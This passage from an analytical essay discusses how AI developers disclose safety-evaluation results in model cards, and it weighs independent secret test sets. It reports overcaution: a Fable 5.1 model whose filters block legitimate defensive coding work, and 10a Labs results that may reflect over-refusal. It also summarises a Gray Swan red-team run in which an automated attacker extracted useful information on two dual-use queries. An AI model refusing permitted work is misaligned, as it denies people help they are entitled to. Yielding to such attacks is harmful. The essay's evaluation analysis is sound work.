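Disclosure still limits this kind of tuning. Readers could spot a set full of easy prompts from the number that every earlier model passed. If the company doubled the fraud category in its next card, readers would see it. To mislead them, a developer would have to skew the set consistently from card to card or publish false numbers, which is much more serious than choosing a flattering average.

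Developers also have a competitive reason to say less. A company that publishes an 85% on drugs may see that figure in a headline, while a rival with the same weakness publishes one average and attracts no attention. This problem, which no company can solve alone, is probably the best argument for a common format, whether companies agree on one or a regulator requires it. Even a requirement to report the number of prompts and both rates for each category would remove most of the penalty for candour, because every company would have some bad results.

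### Hidden test sets run by outsiders

Alternatively, an independent organisation could write the prompts, keep them secret and run them on every company's model, so that no developer chooses the mix for its own report. MLCommons does something close to this with AILuminate. Secrecy keeps the prompts from leaking into training data, and a shared test makes different companies' scores comparable, which private tests at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do.

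Keeping the prompts secret is hard, however. An outside organisation usually tests a commercial model through the developer's API, so every prompt passes through the developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep or use the prompts, they are no longer secret after the first run. The organisation can write new prompts for each round, but then it has the same problem as the developers, because scores from different rounds come from different tests.

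Outside testers also have to choose a ratio, a level of difficulty and a list of categories. Their choices may be more neutral than a developer's, but readers still need to know them. In one outside test in the Fable 5.1 card, the security firm Gray Swan wrote its own set of 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and ran an automated attacker against the model with its safeguards in place. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Readers can understand that result without seeing any of the queries.

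The other firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts about cybersecurity and reported that the model's refusals were "consistently restrictive". Anthropic does not say how many of those prompts were harmful. The result is good news if nearly all of them were, but it may be a sign of over-refusal if many were legitimate. Over-refusal is a real possibility for this model, since Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that Fable 5.1's filters block more defensive coding work than those on Opus 5.
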